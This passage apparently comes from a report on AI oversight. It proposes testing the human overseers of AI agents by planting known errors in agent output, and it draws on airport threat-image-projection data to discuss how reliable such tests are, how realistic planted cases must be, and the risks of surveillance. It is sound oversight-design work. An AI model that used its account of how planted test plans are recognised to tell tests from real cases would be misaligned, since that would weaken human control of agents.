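An experiment lasts a few hours, and its participants know they are being tested. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring how overseers perform in ordinary work by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether overseers catch them. An overseer who misses an error could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years. Software adds images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of the bags that screeners inspect. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, which is good evidence that planted errors are a useful test.

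However, a reliable score for one person takes many tests. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, but only if the images were difficult enough. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, which would take about 170 images by their formula. An overseer who handled 50 requests a day, one of them with a planted error, would need 170 working days to see that many. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing two reports across a whole team than for grading individuals.

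The airport's system recorded only hits and misses. An organisation testing overseers should also plant safe plans with spurious counterexamples. Otherwise, an overseer who stops every plan will get the best score.

Reviewing planted cases takes time away from real ones, and the system must never run a test plan, even if an overseer approves it. Planted cases also have to look real. At one airport, screeners considered about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Overseers who learned to recognise planted plans could score well without getting better at judging real ones. Basing the tests on past violations by the organisation's own agents would make them harder to recognise as tests.

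Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate employees. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Reporting results only for the team would reduce both risks, but then nobody would know who needed a break or more training. One compromise is to show individual results only to the overseer concerned, immediately after each decision. Immediate feedback is necessary anyway, because an overseer who approved a planted deletion and later noticed the mistake might try to recover a database that nobody had deleted.
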